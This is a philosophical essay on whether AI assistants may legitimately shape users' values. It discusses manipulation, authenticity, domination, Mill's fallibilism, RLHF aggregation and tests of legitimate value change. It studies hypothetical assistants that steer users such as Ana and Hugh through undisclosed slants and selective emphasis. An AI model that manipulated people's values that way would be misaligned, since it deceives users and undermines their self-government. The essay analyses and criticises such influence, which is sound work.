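Manipulation does not always bypass a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that hypnosis and subliminal advertising would bypass reasoning completely if they worked as people imagine, but guilt trips and nagging do not. Massimo Renzo, whose view the entry discusses, thinks that manipulators need their victims to reason, because they arrange matters so that the victim's own reasoning serves their ends. If Ana's assistant mentioned her father's contempt whenever she wavered about the new job, she would still weigh her options, but using considerations the assistant had chosen to sway her. On Renzo's account, even someone who manipulates Ana out of kindness, to get her to a goal she already has, imposes on her his own end of seeing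 her reach it.

A critic may worry that this leaves unemotional argument as the only acceptable influence. Bioethicists have often counted everything between rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation, but Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, points out that many forms of influence fall between the two. A Kantian can reply that feelings often help people notice reasons. If the assistant describes how lonely Ana's partner would be, it appeals to her sympathy, but his loneliness is also a reason for her to stay. The assistant would manipulate her if it made her feel more guilt than the facts justify.

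Sarah Buss raised a more serious objection in 2005, arguing that the duty not to manipulate or deceive people has little to do with autonomy. In her view, manipulation leaves the victim able to choose, and usually depends on her making a choice. Buss also argues that an autonomous person would not rationally refuse all manipulation, because it pervades human life and is often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate through manipulation.

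The second part is easier to answer. Manipulation can be common and still be harmful, and *Manipulative Actions* observes that people who would never assault or rob anyone often manipulate those they love. Martin and Strudler, in *Much Ado About Truth*, hold that seducers who deceive or exploit a weakness attack the other person's autonomy. Defenders of the Kantian argument can also accept that some manipulation in courtship is innocent but deny that it resembles the wrongful kind. Lovers usually charm each other, take similar risks and know roughly what is going on. Ana has no comparable influence over her assistant, and may not know that it is charming her.

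The first part of Buss's case is harder to answer. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan describes a psychology class that conditioned its behaviourist professor to leave his favourite corner of the room by rewarding him with approving expressions. He could have stood wherever he liked, but Greenspan thinks that in a more serious case he could reasonably resent the students for arranging his choices to suit their ends. She accepts that people constantly adjust to one another without reflection, and objects only when someone decides to exploit this. An assistant that praised Ana each time she leaned towards the job would resemble the class, even if no one had planned it. Greenspan also allows for unplanned influence, giving the example of someone who approves of women mainly in supportive roles without realising it.

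Defenders of autonomy can also say that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve the ends they have chosen. This explains why it would be wrong to lie to Ana about rents in the new city, but not why it would be wrong to change her ends. Darwall, in *Value of Autonomy*, distinguishes four kinds of autonomy, and they show the gap:

| Kind of autonomy | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Agential | Performs a genuine action that others can attribute to her |
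| Rational | Acts on what she believes are the weightiest reasons |
| Moral | Chooses in accord with her own moral convictions |
| Personal | Determines her conduct by the values she cherishes most |

If the assistant has made Ana value her career above everything else, and she takes the job for that reason, she appears to have all four. Buss's objection is therefore stronger against a limit on value-shaping than against a ban on lying. Anyone who thinks Ana has lost some autonomy has to consider how she acquired her values.

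### The origin of a person's values

The argument from authenticity does this directly:

1. A person governs her own life only if the values she lives by are her own.
2. Values that someone else has installed in her are not her own.
3. AI systems can install values in their users.
4. A system that does so therefore reduces its users' self-government, however content they are afterwards.

Much of the autonomy argument's appeal comes from extreme cases. Writers on free will imagine a brainwasher who reprograms nearly everything in a victim's mind, and most people think the victim is no longer free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers have explored whether ordinary manipulation also reduces freedom, to a lesser degree. Two weeks of conversation with an assistant are much closer to ordinary manipulation than to brainwashing, so the lack of work on ordinary manipulation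 matters to the argument.

A more common objection is that all values have outside causes. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who called the idea of an autonomous person free of every external influence "a philosophical fantasy". Feminist and communitarian critics made similar complaints about liberal theory's independent individual. Ana learned from a teacher to love her work and from her parents to value loyalty. If these count as installed values, nobody has values of her own for an AI system to take away.

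Historical accounts of autonomy answer this by distinguishing between the causes of a value. Under Christman's non-alienation test, the second premise is that a value is not a person's own if she would disown it if she learned how she acquired it. Ana would hardly give up her love of pharmacy because a good teacher had inspired it, but she might well disown her new ambition if she learned that a recruitment firm had paid for the assistant's enthusiasm.

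This revision also answers a common defence of slanted systems, that an answer has to put something first and will therefore influence people anyway. In an analogy from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, passengers on a crowded underground train cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not entitle a man to push a rival for a job out of the door. Ana could likewise accept the influence that is unavoidable and still object to a company that chose the slant for its own benefit.

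Historical accounts still rely on people to judge the history of their own values, and Cavalli describes an experiment that casts doubt on their ability to do so. Researchers at Lund University asked people which of several faces they found most attractive, then handed them a photo of one they had not chosen. Most of them missed the switch and explained their reasons for a choice they had never made. Ana could give an equally sincere account of how her ambition grew and be just as wrong, although people may know their religion better than their taste in faces.

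She would judge better if the company told her honestly how it had trained and instructed the assistant. Even then, the argument would give a reason to look for criteria of legitimate value change but wouldn't provide them. As Prunkl notes, policymakers who want to protect authenticity must first decide which outside influences are permissible.

### Power over other people's values

A company could satisfy both arguments so far by never manipulating anyone, even if it had the power to start at any time. Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination, in *Republicanism* (1997), explains why that power might matter. Pettit thinks a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the slave lives as he likes only by the master's permission. He counts the non-rational shaping of beliefs and desires as a form of interference.

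1. People are unfree to the extent that someone else can interfere with their choices at will, even if that person is kind and never does so.
2. Someone who can shape people's values can interfere with all the choices that depend on those values.
3. Companies that control widely used AI systems have this power, and their users have no effective check on it.
4. Those users are therefore less free than they should be, whatever values the companies favour.

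Critics of Pettit reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. Parents, teachers and novelists can all shape values, and it would be strange to call everyone near them unfree. A company with a reputation to protect may be very unlikely to abuse its position, and a dissatisfied user can leave.

A defender of non-domination would say that a kind master is also unlikely to interfere, but still dominates. The comparison with teachers and novelists also favours the defender, since others supervise teachers, and a reader usually knows whose book she is reading and can pick up another. Being able to switch AI assistants protects people less well, because Ana will not leave over a slant she hasn't noticed, and the three leading assistants in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues all moved people's priorities in the same direction.

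The claim that companies have this power is less certain. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured had faded by the next task, and nobody has shown that a company can reliably give millions of people lasting values of its choice. For now, the argument makes a stronger case for establishing checks before such power exists than for concluding that users are already dominated.

Users' consent to an AI system's influence does not settle whether that influence respects their autonomy. Greenspan imagines that Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the sirens safely, and the crew take the opportunity to mutiny. He gave them the power voluntarily, but they violate his autonomy by using it for something else. Ana likewise gives her assistant some influence for a purpose when she asks for help. Greenspan's explanation of what is wrong with manipulation is close to Pettit's.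 She objects to someone taking more than a fair share of power over another person's choices, which is why an employee who manipulates a domineering boss seems less blameworthy than a boss who manipulates an employee.

It follows that the remedy is to give people control over the influence. A company could still influence people a great deal if they, or institutions acting for them, could inspect, contest and stop that influence. But a company that held back out of good will alone would still dominate its users.

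### Who bears the duty?

Several parties share control of a commercial assistant. The developer trains the model and decides which answers to reward. An operator, a company that builds a product on the model, writes the assistant's standing instructions. If a recruitment site provided Ana's assistant, the site could instruct it to sound enthusiastic about relocation, and the developer might never find out. In the experiments on writing assistants, hidden instructions of this kind shifted people's opinions.

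The system itself could dominate or disrespect Ana only if it were an agent of the right kind. Laitinen and Sahlgren think no present system is one, though they acknowledge that experts disagree. They compare AI systems to hearts, which ought to pump blood but have no duty to do so. They work out what an AI system ought to be like by asking what a human with similar abilities would owe to the people affected. If a careers adviser ought to admit to steering a client when she asks, people ought to build the system to disclose any steering on request.

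Laitinen and Sahlgren distribute the resulting duties among engineers, sellers, users, maintenance staff and legislators. With so many parties responsible, each could blame the others, so it seems best to assign duties according to what each party controls. The developer should be responsible for the model's general slant, because only the developer can retrain it. The operator should be responsible for its own instructions, and legislators for checks that neither company has much reason to impose on itself.

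Blame is harder to assign when nobody intended the influence. Suppose a company's software tests thousands of notifications and keeps the ones that bring people back, which turn out to be those that play on loneliness. People who think manipulation requires intent would say this isn't manipulation, while those who define manipulation in terms of carelessness would blame the designers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a compromise, in which software manipulates people only in a loose sense.

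*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* separates what the influencer does from what happens to the person influenced. It holds that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, so technology can leave a person manipulated even if nobody acted manipulatively. On this view, Ana could sensibly complain about a slant nobody planned, but she would still have to show that the slant was unjust. The verdict of carelessness is the most useful for assigning duties because it identifies people who could have tested the system and did not.

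These duties do not weaken as users become more dependent. Laitinen and Sahlgren base respect for autonomy on people's capacity for it, including capacity that others have kept them from developing. If respect were due only to people who already lead autonomous lives, a society that prevented some of its members from doing so would escape criticism. For the same reason, a company whose product had impaired its users' judgment could not claim that they now had less autonomy to respect.

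### The possibility of being wrong

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people need freedom because they are fallible. They discover better ways to live by arguing with one another and by trying out different lives, which he called experiments in living. An argument about AI can start from the same idea:

1. People have often been wrong about what is worth valuing, and developers may be wrong now.
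2. People correct such errors by comparing different values and remaining free to revise their own.
3. A system that steers millions of people towards the same values leaves fewer alternatives to compare, and may make revision less likely.
4. Developers should therefore not steer people's values on a large scale, even towards values they believe are right.

An AI system that everyone uses can be more dangerous than many separate human advisers, even if its error rate is the same. Suppose that 10 million people each consult one of 1,000 human advisers, and that each adviser has an independent 10 per cent chance of promoting some mistaken value. On average, a million people will receive the mistaken advice, but it is practically certain that more than 8 million will hear something else, and the others can learn from them. If all 10 million instead consult one AI system with the same 10 per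 cent chance of error, the average is still a million, but there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone hears the mistake and nobody has an adviser who disagrees. The contrast will be less stark in practice, because real users also have friends, books and rival products.

Mill had a similar worry about schools. He opposed a general state education because he thought it would mould people to be alike, though he accepted state schools as one of many competing experiments. By that standard, an AI system with firm values could be acceptable in a world with many different systems but objectionable if it were the only one.

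A critic can object that users are fallible too, and that a system that never challenges them could preserve their errors. People gave up their approval of slavery partly because others set out to change their values. The argument's only reason for protecting freedom is that freedom helps people find the truth, so the argument also seems to fail if an AI system becomes better than people at recognising moral error.

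Mill's view allows for most of this. He encouraged people to challenge one another's values and objected to silencing replies. The abolitionists' opponents could answer them in public, and anyone could judge the exchange. An assistant can disagree with a user on the same terms. The argument counts as much against a system that holds people to their present values as against one that converts them. If a developer claimed that its system had superior moral judgment, people would need an independent way to check. If the system had already shaped the values they used to check it, their agreement would prove little. But the argument is still conditional. It protects Ana's freedom to revise her ambition because freedom helps people find out what is worthwhile, not because the decision is hers.

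### What should developers align a system with?

These arguments affect what developers aim for when they align a system, as well as what it may do in conversation. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover her values for herself. They would prefer that developers not train assistants to embody a predetermined set of good values, and they warn that substituting an assistant's value judgments for a user's risks disempowering her, even when it is well-intentioned. They connect this view with the work of the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who tried to restore his clients' ability to sense what mattered to them and act on it.

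Sharma and colleagues don't think deference always disempowers people. Children defer to their parents, and some adults choose to live under another's authority. Laitinen and Sahlgren, by contrast, count willing deference as a threat to autonomy and think AI systems should discourage it. If a user asks an assistant to tell her what is right, Sharma and colleagues would want to know whether the answer leads her away from her own values, while Laitinen and Sahlgren would object that she is not forming her own judgment at all.

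A good assistant can help Ana discover her values if they already exist, but she may partly create them by deciding what sort of person to be. In that case, there may be no fact about which values are authentically hers until she decides. A system that treats values as a matter for personal discovery is also not neutral, because many religious people think that values come from revelation or tradition.

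*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a developer cannot avoid questions about shaping values by having an assistant give people what they prefer, at least when it helps someone over a long period. Her preferences will change, and the assistant has to serve some version of them. Serving the preferences she would have if she were better informed works when she changes her mind because she has learned something. But people's preferences also change because they drift, choose a new way of life, or take up an art in order to come to appreciate it. In these cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so the assistant cannot use that standard to choose between them.

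Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits it is uncertain about what a person values. When she must choose between options she cannot easily compare, it helps her understand them and stays neutral about which is best. It gives her values priority over her passing requests, lets those values grow without manipulating them, and respects other people. It would explain to Ana what each city offers and let her decide how to rank love and work.

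This ideal already includes respect for autonomy, so the proposal applies the four arguments rather than adding a fifth. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues showed that the proposal requires more than neutrality about the final answer, so a developer would also have to examine which considerations the assistant mentions and how much space it gives them.

### Communities and the values of a few societies

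Most of these questions concern one user, but a single model serves people in many societies. Developers who use RLHF usually combine ratings from many people in one reward model, which can give a majority more influence than its share of the raters. Suppose that 70 per cent of raters prefer advice that favours independence, and 30 per cent prefer advice that favours family duty. Under the usual formula, the first kind of advice scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher. A system trained only to maximise the score would give that advice every time. Training usually also includes a penalty for departing from the original model, which reduces this effect. If the original model gave both kinds of advice equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.25, the trained system would favour independence about 97 per cent of the time.

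In a more troubling example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most raters do not notice demeaning remarks about some group, so a model that learns from them produces such remarks, and the people who do notice are outvoted. One remedy is to give more weight to the people the remarks would harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that any company will build a system that serves all of humanity impartially, because companies answer to investors and national governments. They fear a "tyranny of creator values" and would prefer many systems, each governed by standards that the people concerned have negotiated.

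A community may have a complaint even if no individual member is harmed. The Greeks first applied the word "autonomy" to self-governing city-states, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains, and writers generally applied it to persons only later. If communities have a claim to shape their common life, they can object when foreign companies influence it without giving them a say. The objection depends on whether models lean towards the values of a few societies. The findings about ChatGPT's American slant are evidence of such a lean, but they do not show how much a model has changed any community's values.

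Members of a community also disagree with one another. A young woman may ask an assistant whether she has to accept the marriage her parents have arranged. If the assistant defers to the prevailing view where she lives, it protects the community's power at the expense of her autonomy. Ideas have always crossed borders, and people in authority have often called them foreign to silence dissenters. The community's claim is therefore most defensible as a claim to help set a system's standards. Such a claim puts duties on developers without giving anyone a right to keep ideas from the woman.

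Autonomy may itself be a value that AI models spread. Laitinen and Sahlgren acknowledge that even a supposedly neutral demand for respect assumes a particular view of what autonomy is and why it matters. A system that urged everyone to question tradition would fit some societies' ideals much better than others'. But someone who values obedience to her tradition also has reason to object to hidden influence, because she wants her tradition, not a software company, to guide her. A limit on hidden influence is therefore easier to defend across cultures than a policy of making everyone more independent.

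### How strong is the limit?

An absolute constraint would forbid an AI system from manipulating people's values, whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests such a rule with the case of a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. Most people think an interrogator may manipulate her into revealing where it is. The rule also becomes absurd if "manipulation" covers everything other than rational persuasion, because an assistant could then never influence anyone with a joke or a kind tone.

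An absolute rule against manipulation is easier to defend as a company policy. An interrogator makes one exception in one emergency, but a developer that trains a system to make exceptions adopts a practice for millions of conversations. The developer also has a commercial interest in how widely those exceptions apply. It might therefore do best to forbid manipulation outright, even if manipulation would occasionally be justified.

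Many philosophers treat autonomy as a weighty reason that other reasons can outweigh. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The manipulation may be right overall, but honest help would have been better if it would have worked. Marcia Baron adds that in some settings there is no wrong to outweigh, as when a playwright works on an audience's emotions. Weighing is risky because a company can nearly always find a benefit to set against autonomy, particularly when it multiplies a small benefit by millions of users.

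Under a condition on process, whether a change in someone's values is legitimate depends only on how the change comes about, not on how good the result is.

| Strength of limit | Hidden pressure on Ana to take the job | Hidden pressure on a man planning an attack | Open argument that changes Ana's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute constraint | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Weighty reason | Wrong unless something more important justifies it | Allowed if no honest method would work | Allowed |
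| Condition on process | Any change in her values is illegitimate | Any change in his values is illegitimate, though stopping him may still be right | Allowed |

The arguments support limits of different strengths. The Kantian argument comes closest to an absolute constraint, though most of its defenders today could accept the interrogator's exception. Mill's argument gives a weighty reason against shaping people's values, since it depends on the benefits of freedom. The argument from authenticity supports a condition on how values change, and the argument from non-domination adds a condition on who controls the process.

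A condition on process can be combined with a weighty reason. The condition determines whether a person has a complaint, and the weight of the reason determines what could override it. Laitinen and Sahlgren use an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor to show that the weight varies: restricting someone's religion is a serious matter, while making her stop at a red light hardly affects her autonomy. A hidden slant in an assistant's film recommendations and one in its answers about faith could fail the same condition, but the slant about faith would need a much stronger justification.

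## Which ways of changing a person's values are legitimate?

If the legitimacy of a change depends on the process behind it, someone has to say which processes are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran raise a difficulty in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that no design is neutral because every product makes some actions easier than others and so affects what its users learn to do and eventually want. Even asking people what they want can change it. People think better of a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though both figures describe the same outcomes. After choosing between two options, people often value the chosen option more, and the rejected one less, than they did before.

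Companies cannot avoid influencing people by keeping quiet. A social media feed has to show posts in some order. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what appeared in people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed, although nobody tried to persuade them. Any other order would presumably have had some effect too.

A ban on all influence is therefore unworkable, but that doesn't make every influence acceptable. Kanwal and Tran consider influence on preferences natural and expected, and ask which forms of it developers should allow.

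### Self-determination

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann (2023) claims that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect these changes. From this she concludes that developers have to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

On Ammann's account, a person can add a value, replace one, or refine one she has. Someone might replace a value by giving up meat after changing her view of animals. Someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things might refine that value by coming to think it also rules out misleading people with true statements. Ammann argues that such changes are inevitable because people have limited minds and cannot consider everything in advance. Modern contraception, for example, raised questions about sex,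 marriage and the role of women on which people had not yet formed a view. It is hard to believe that they already held the answers in some latent form, because their minds would have had to represent everything they would ever need to evaluate.

She takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions rather than the quality of their decisions. Her examples are people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively until he enjoys the music. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same value, so if something is wrong only in Elsa's case, it must be the way she acquired that value.

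Ammann thinks the difference is self-determination, which depends on how much the person drives the process and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but the cult then exploited her psychology to keep the process going.

A third person, Finley, has no interest in jazz until a recommender system starts showing videos about it. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed. Ammann thinks this case has features of both the other cases. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz either, and the platform's commercial interests influenced what it recommended. Most value-shaping by AI assistants is more like Finley's case than Elsa's, so the account gives the least clear answers in the cases where developers most need guidance. Ammann accepts that self-determination is only part of what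 makes a change legitimate, and suggests testing the idea on parenting and education.

One critic tests Ammann's account with a pill that pays a million dollars and makes the person who takes it slightly more like a mass murderer, and so more willing to take another. Someone might take one pill after signing an agreement that restricts what his future self may do, and his future self may well object. The critic doesn't know whether this arrangement is legitimate. The two parts of Ammann's account conflict over it, because the earlier self directs the process by removing the later self's power to redirect it. Siding with the earlier self because murder is wrong would mean judging the values themselves, which a procedural account was supposed to avoid. A milder version of the same problem arises when Alice asks her assistant to refuse her later requests for junk food.

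Another critic compares some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. If a person endorses the change now, and would still endorse it if she knew much more, the critic argues that it may not matter that she cannot turn back. Ammann replies that a better-informed person might develop in several directions, so there may be no single ideal self to consult, and nobody knows what an ideal self would accept. She admits that her standard would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world oppose war, unless people could back out of the process. She accepts this because she thinks that abandoning legitimacy would risk something much worse.

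The most radical objection is that a person's deepest values should never change. On this view, apparent changes in values are only changes in means. A man who loses interest in a yellow box when he learns that it contains no chocolates still values chocolate. Ammann replies that one can always explain a change away by inventing a deeper value. If Garry comes to love poetry, someone can say that he valued pleasure all along and has found a new source of it, but this wouldn't have helped anyone predict the change.

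The critic also concedes that people are often confused about which of their values are deepest. A system that tried to protect those values would have to guess what they are, and a wrong guess could entrench a mistake. On the critic's view, a person's deepest values include views about how her other values should change. Those views already provide a standard of legitimate change, so the objection gives no reason to do without one.

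### Aspiration, transformation and value collapse

A system that leaves everybody's values as they are would not respect autonomy, though a cautious developer might still prefer one. In the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, people sometimes pursue something because they want to learn to value it, with only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Daniel was doing this with jazz. An assistant that faithfully served his existing tastes would have noticed that jazz sent him to sleep and suggested something else, frustrating his own effort to change those tastes.

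L. A. Paul describes a more abrupt kind of change, the transformative experience, which alters a person's values in ways she cannot fully imagine beforehand. Becoming a parent or living in an unfamiliar culture can be such an experience. Having a child might be a mistake by the values she has now but the best decision of her life by the values she would have as a parent. If an AI assistant decided which set of values counts, it would be making the choice for her.

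Paul's cases also challenge Ammann's account. A new parent cannot slow or reverse the change in her values, and may have had little idea where it would lead, but few people would call her resulting love for the child illegitimate. It seems to be enough that she chose the experience and that nobody used it to control her. The ability to reverse a change is therefore best seen as a safeguard against other people's influence, not a requirement for every change.

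A system can also obstruct change without forbidding anything. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes two friends who let their fitness trackers dominate a holiday in Europe. They would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners if they had not reached the day's target. Nguyen uses "value capture" for cases where a person with rich and subtle values enters an environment that offers simplified, usually numerical versions of them, and the simplified versions take over her practical reasoning. He thinks people damage their own autonomy when they internalise such measures, because they outsource deliberation about their values.

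Ammann uses Nguyen's related idea of value collapse to explain why such changes are hard to undo. Values direct attention, so a student who cares about learning will notice an interesting digression. Once she treats her grade average as the measure of learning, she has a sharper idea of what counts and pays less attention to everything else, including digressions. Since these might show her what the average leaves out, she is less likely to discover that her new value is too simple.

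Nguyen went through something similar. According to the podcast 99% Invisible, he came to assume that success in philosophy meant climbing the journal rankings, and became so bored with his own writing that he nearly left the profession. He then ignored the rankings and followed his curiosity. He could still feel bored, which suggests that collapse is not always complete. John and Shelley may have had no such warning, because people often enjoy reaching their targets.

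Ammann expects AI to intensify this process. A manager reading job applications may realise halfway through that she wants someone quite different from the person she advertised for. If she hands the task to software that optimises her original criteria, she never finds this out. The same could happen to someone who asks an assistant to find him a hobby that suits his existing values. The argument is plausible, but it rests on examples and a proposed mechanism. Nobody has measured the effect in users of AI assistants. Ammann also says that making values explicit is often useful and does not always narrow attention. An assistant that can discuss at length what people love about poetry might broaden someone's values in ways a step counter could not.

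### Six tests and one case

Writers on influence have proposed several ways to tell whether a change is legitimate. Suppose Hugh, a tax lawyer with two young daughters, starts using an AI assistant in January to manage his workload. He puts his career first and hopes to become a partner in his firm. He accepts terms saying that the assistant will adapt to him and may make suggestions about his wellbeing. He gets into the habit of talking to it late at night.

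The developer trained the assistant on users' ratings, and users rate it higher when it asks about the people they love. So it mentions Hugh's daughters far more often than his work. Everything it tells him is true. Nobody at the company meant to change his priorities, and nobody has told him about the pattern. By July, he values family above career. He turns down a partnership and is glad he did.

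| Test | What it asks | Verdict on Hugh's change |
|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Did he agree to this influence beforehand? | Fails, unless the vague terms count |
| Later endorsement | Does he approve of the change now? | Passes |
| Ideal reflection | Would he approve if he were fully informed and thinking clearly? | Uncertain, and there may be no single answer |
| Disclosure | Did he know how the assistant was influencing him? | Fails |
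| Responsiveness to reasons | Did he change because of good reasons? | Partly passes |
| Freedom to reverse | Could he stop the process or undo it? | Passes until he refuses the partnership |

A test of prior consent relies on the person's judgment before anyone has influenced it. In January, Hugh wanted help with his workload, and he would probably have refused an assistant that offered to make him less ambitious. But if the test requires consent to a particular outcome, it also rules out changes that no one can foresee, including many that people welcome. Requiring consent to a kind of process works better. Hugh could have agreed to conversations that challenged his priorities without knowing where they would lead. A line about wellbeing in the terms of service is too vague to establish that kind of consent.

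It is also unclear why Hugh's January values should count for so much. A reader of Ammann's account suggested that people care more about professional success than the money or the enjoyment of the work would explain, largely because employers have taught them to. If this is true of Hugh, a test based only on what he wanted in January would protect his firm's influence over him from the assistant's.

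Ideal reflection favours neither January nor July. The question is what Hugh would think if he knew all the facts, including how the developer trained the assistant, and had time to consider them calmly. This is probably the right question, but nobody can observe the answer. Someone has to decide what counts as thinking clearly, and a company making that decision could easily conclude that a clear-thinking Hugh would agree with its product. As Ammann pointed out, there may also be more than one answer. Hugh might settle on family if he reflected after a weekend with his daughters, and on work after winning a difficult case.

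A disclosure requirement seems easier to satisfy. The company could tell users that its assistant often mentions their families because people like it. But warnings did not reduce the influence of slanted writing assistants, and *Behind the Paper*, a researcher's post about AI influence, suggests that preserving autonomy may require limits on invisible steering as well as openness about it. Disclosure is more useful as a way to test a change after it has happened. If the company showed Hugh how often the assistant had mentioned his daughters, and he began to doubt his new priorities, that would be evidence against the change. If he didn't mind, that would be weaker evidence in its favour, because people are good at justifying what they already think.

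Tests based on reasons depend on what persuaded the person. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) focuses on the reasons for which people act, since algorithms often influence people without anyone intending to manipulate them. Graff argues that social media often makes users act on considerations that are not real reasons, and may weaken their ability to recognise the ones that are. Graff adds that a person's reasons should fit her commitments and life plans.

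Hugh had a real reason to change, because he had been missing his daughters' childhood and only a few years of it were left. One way to test whether this reason moved him is to ask whether the same nightly questions would have changed him as much if his daughters had been grown up and living abroad. If so, he was responding to the repetition and not to the facts. Even if the questions would have changed him less, the assistant still gave him mostly reasons on one side. The coherence requirement doesn't settle whether the change was legitimate, because his reasons fit the commitments he had in July but conflict with those he had in January.

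Sharma and colleagues had to draw a similar line when they graded Claude's conversations. Under their instructions, an assistant does not distort a person's value judgment by helping her articulate values she already held but had not fully examined, or by correcting a factual mistake, even if her values change as a result. Both exceptions seem right, and the first may apply to Hugh, who perhaps had always cared most about his daughters and used the conversations to admit it. But the instructions also exempt "genuine learning" as opposed to "inappropriate adoption", so the grader must decide what makes an adoption inappropriate.

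Freedom to reverse is the easiest test for a developer to build into a product. Hugh could have deleted the assistant's memory, switched to another product or asked it to talk only about tax. Until July, he could also have changed his mind easily. Turning down the partnership made the decision hard to undo, even though his values could still change back. But he had no reason to use any of these options, because he didn't know that anything was influencing him. The test works only if users know about the influence, so developers have to combine it with disclosure.

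### What later endorsement can show

Hugh's approval seems like the best evidence, since it is his life. Behavioural economists apply a version of this test to nudges, which are supposed to make people better off by their own judgment. Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) argues that the test works when people know what they want and need clearer information about how to get it, and that it can be extended to people who need help with self-control. The test is ambiguous when people would be content with the results of several different nudges, or when the nudge itself produces the preferences by which they later judge it.

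Suppose an office worker buys sweets every day until the cafeteria moves them out of sight, then stops wanting them and approves of the new layout. Neither preference is obviously the true one. This problem is more serious when a change reshapes someone's life. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the "as judged by themselves" criterion gives no unique answer about transformative experiences, because people might be happy with either choice.

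Ana came to put her career before her relationship, Hugh came to put his family before his career, and both are pleased with the change. If each would have been equally pleased with the opposite change, we cannot tell from their approval which influence was legitimate.

Suppose that 90 per cent of people whose values change legitimately approve afterwards, and that 80 per cent of those whose values change illegitimately also approve, because the influence has altered the standards by which they judge the change. Before asking Hugh, an observer thinks his change is equally likely to be legitimate or illegitimate. If he approves, the probability that it was legitimate rises from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent. If he regrets it, the probability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or about 33 per cent. Regret is more informative than approval because someone who regrets a change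 does so despite whatever the influence did to make him accept it.

Approval would mean more if it did not depend on the assistant. Hugh could stop using it for three months, read how the developer had trained it, talk to friends who liked his old priorities and then consider the question again. This would not restore the person he was in January, but it would show whether the new value could survive without its source. (A value that failed could still have been legitimate, since people also need encouragement to keep to resolutions they made freely.)

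Giving equal weight to the values he holds in each year of his life has the same flaw as real-time reward, though it may seem fairer. If a change lasts long enough, the values it produces will outweigh the earlier ones and justify it. Giving more weight to the earlier years would avoid this, but it would favour whatever he valued first. The choice of weights would need its own moral defence.

### Conditions on how values develop

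Since each test has gaps, developers could require a change to pass several at once. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should try to improve a person's wellbeing, but only in ways that satisfy five conditions on how her preferences and beliefs develop. They divide preferences into layers of passing wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and abstract values, and allow that these may conflict.

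| Condition | What it requires of the system | Hugh's case |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | It keeps conflict between the layers of his preferences within a limit | Probably passes, if he had felt torn between work and home |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, he is not too dissatisfied with how things have gone | Passes |
| Bounded influence | It doesn't move his preferences too far from where they would otherwise be | Depends on the comparison |
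| Epistemic integrity | It doesn't make his factual beliefs less accurate, where those beliefs affect his preferences | Passes, unless its omissions misled him |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | It keeps his options open when it is unsure what he wants | Doubtful, if it never suggested asking the firm to wait |

Coherence alone would be a poor guide, since a fanatic may have no inner conflict. It also wouldn't settle which of Hugh's values to change, since a system could make him coherent by weakening either his ambition or his attachment to his daughters. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as every test based on later approval, because it uses the preferences Hugh has at the end to evaluate the whole process. Kanwal and Tran mention the option of requiring approval over a longer period, but that would not help if the whole period came after the change.

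Bounded influence is the most distinctive condition, and it has a mathematical form. Let θ_t be a person's preferences at time t. The influence of a policy π at that time is the distance d between her expected preferences under π and under a comparison policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

The sum of these distances over all time steps must not exceed a budget B, and the distance at any one step must not exceed a cap δ_max.

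Suppose a score from 0 to 1 measures how much weight Hugh gives to family relative to career. The score would have stayed at 0.40 without the assistant, but with it the score rises by 0.05 a month and reaches 0.70 after six months. The monthly distances from 0.40 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, which add up to 1.05. If the score then stays at 0.70, each further month adds 0.30. A budget of 2 would run out in the tenth month, even though the assistant had not changed his score since the sixth. So a modest but lasting change eventually exceeds any fixed budget if the system's horizon is long enough, while a much larger change that lasts only a month might not.

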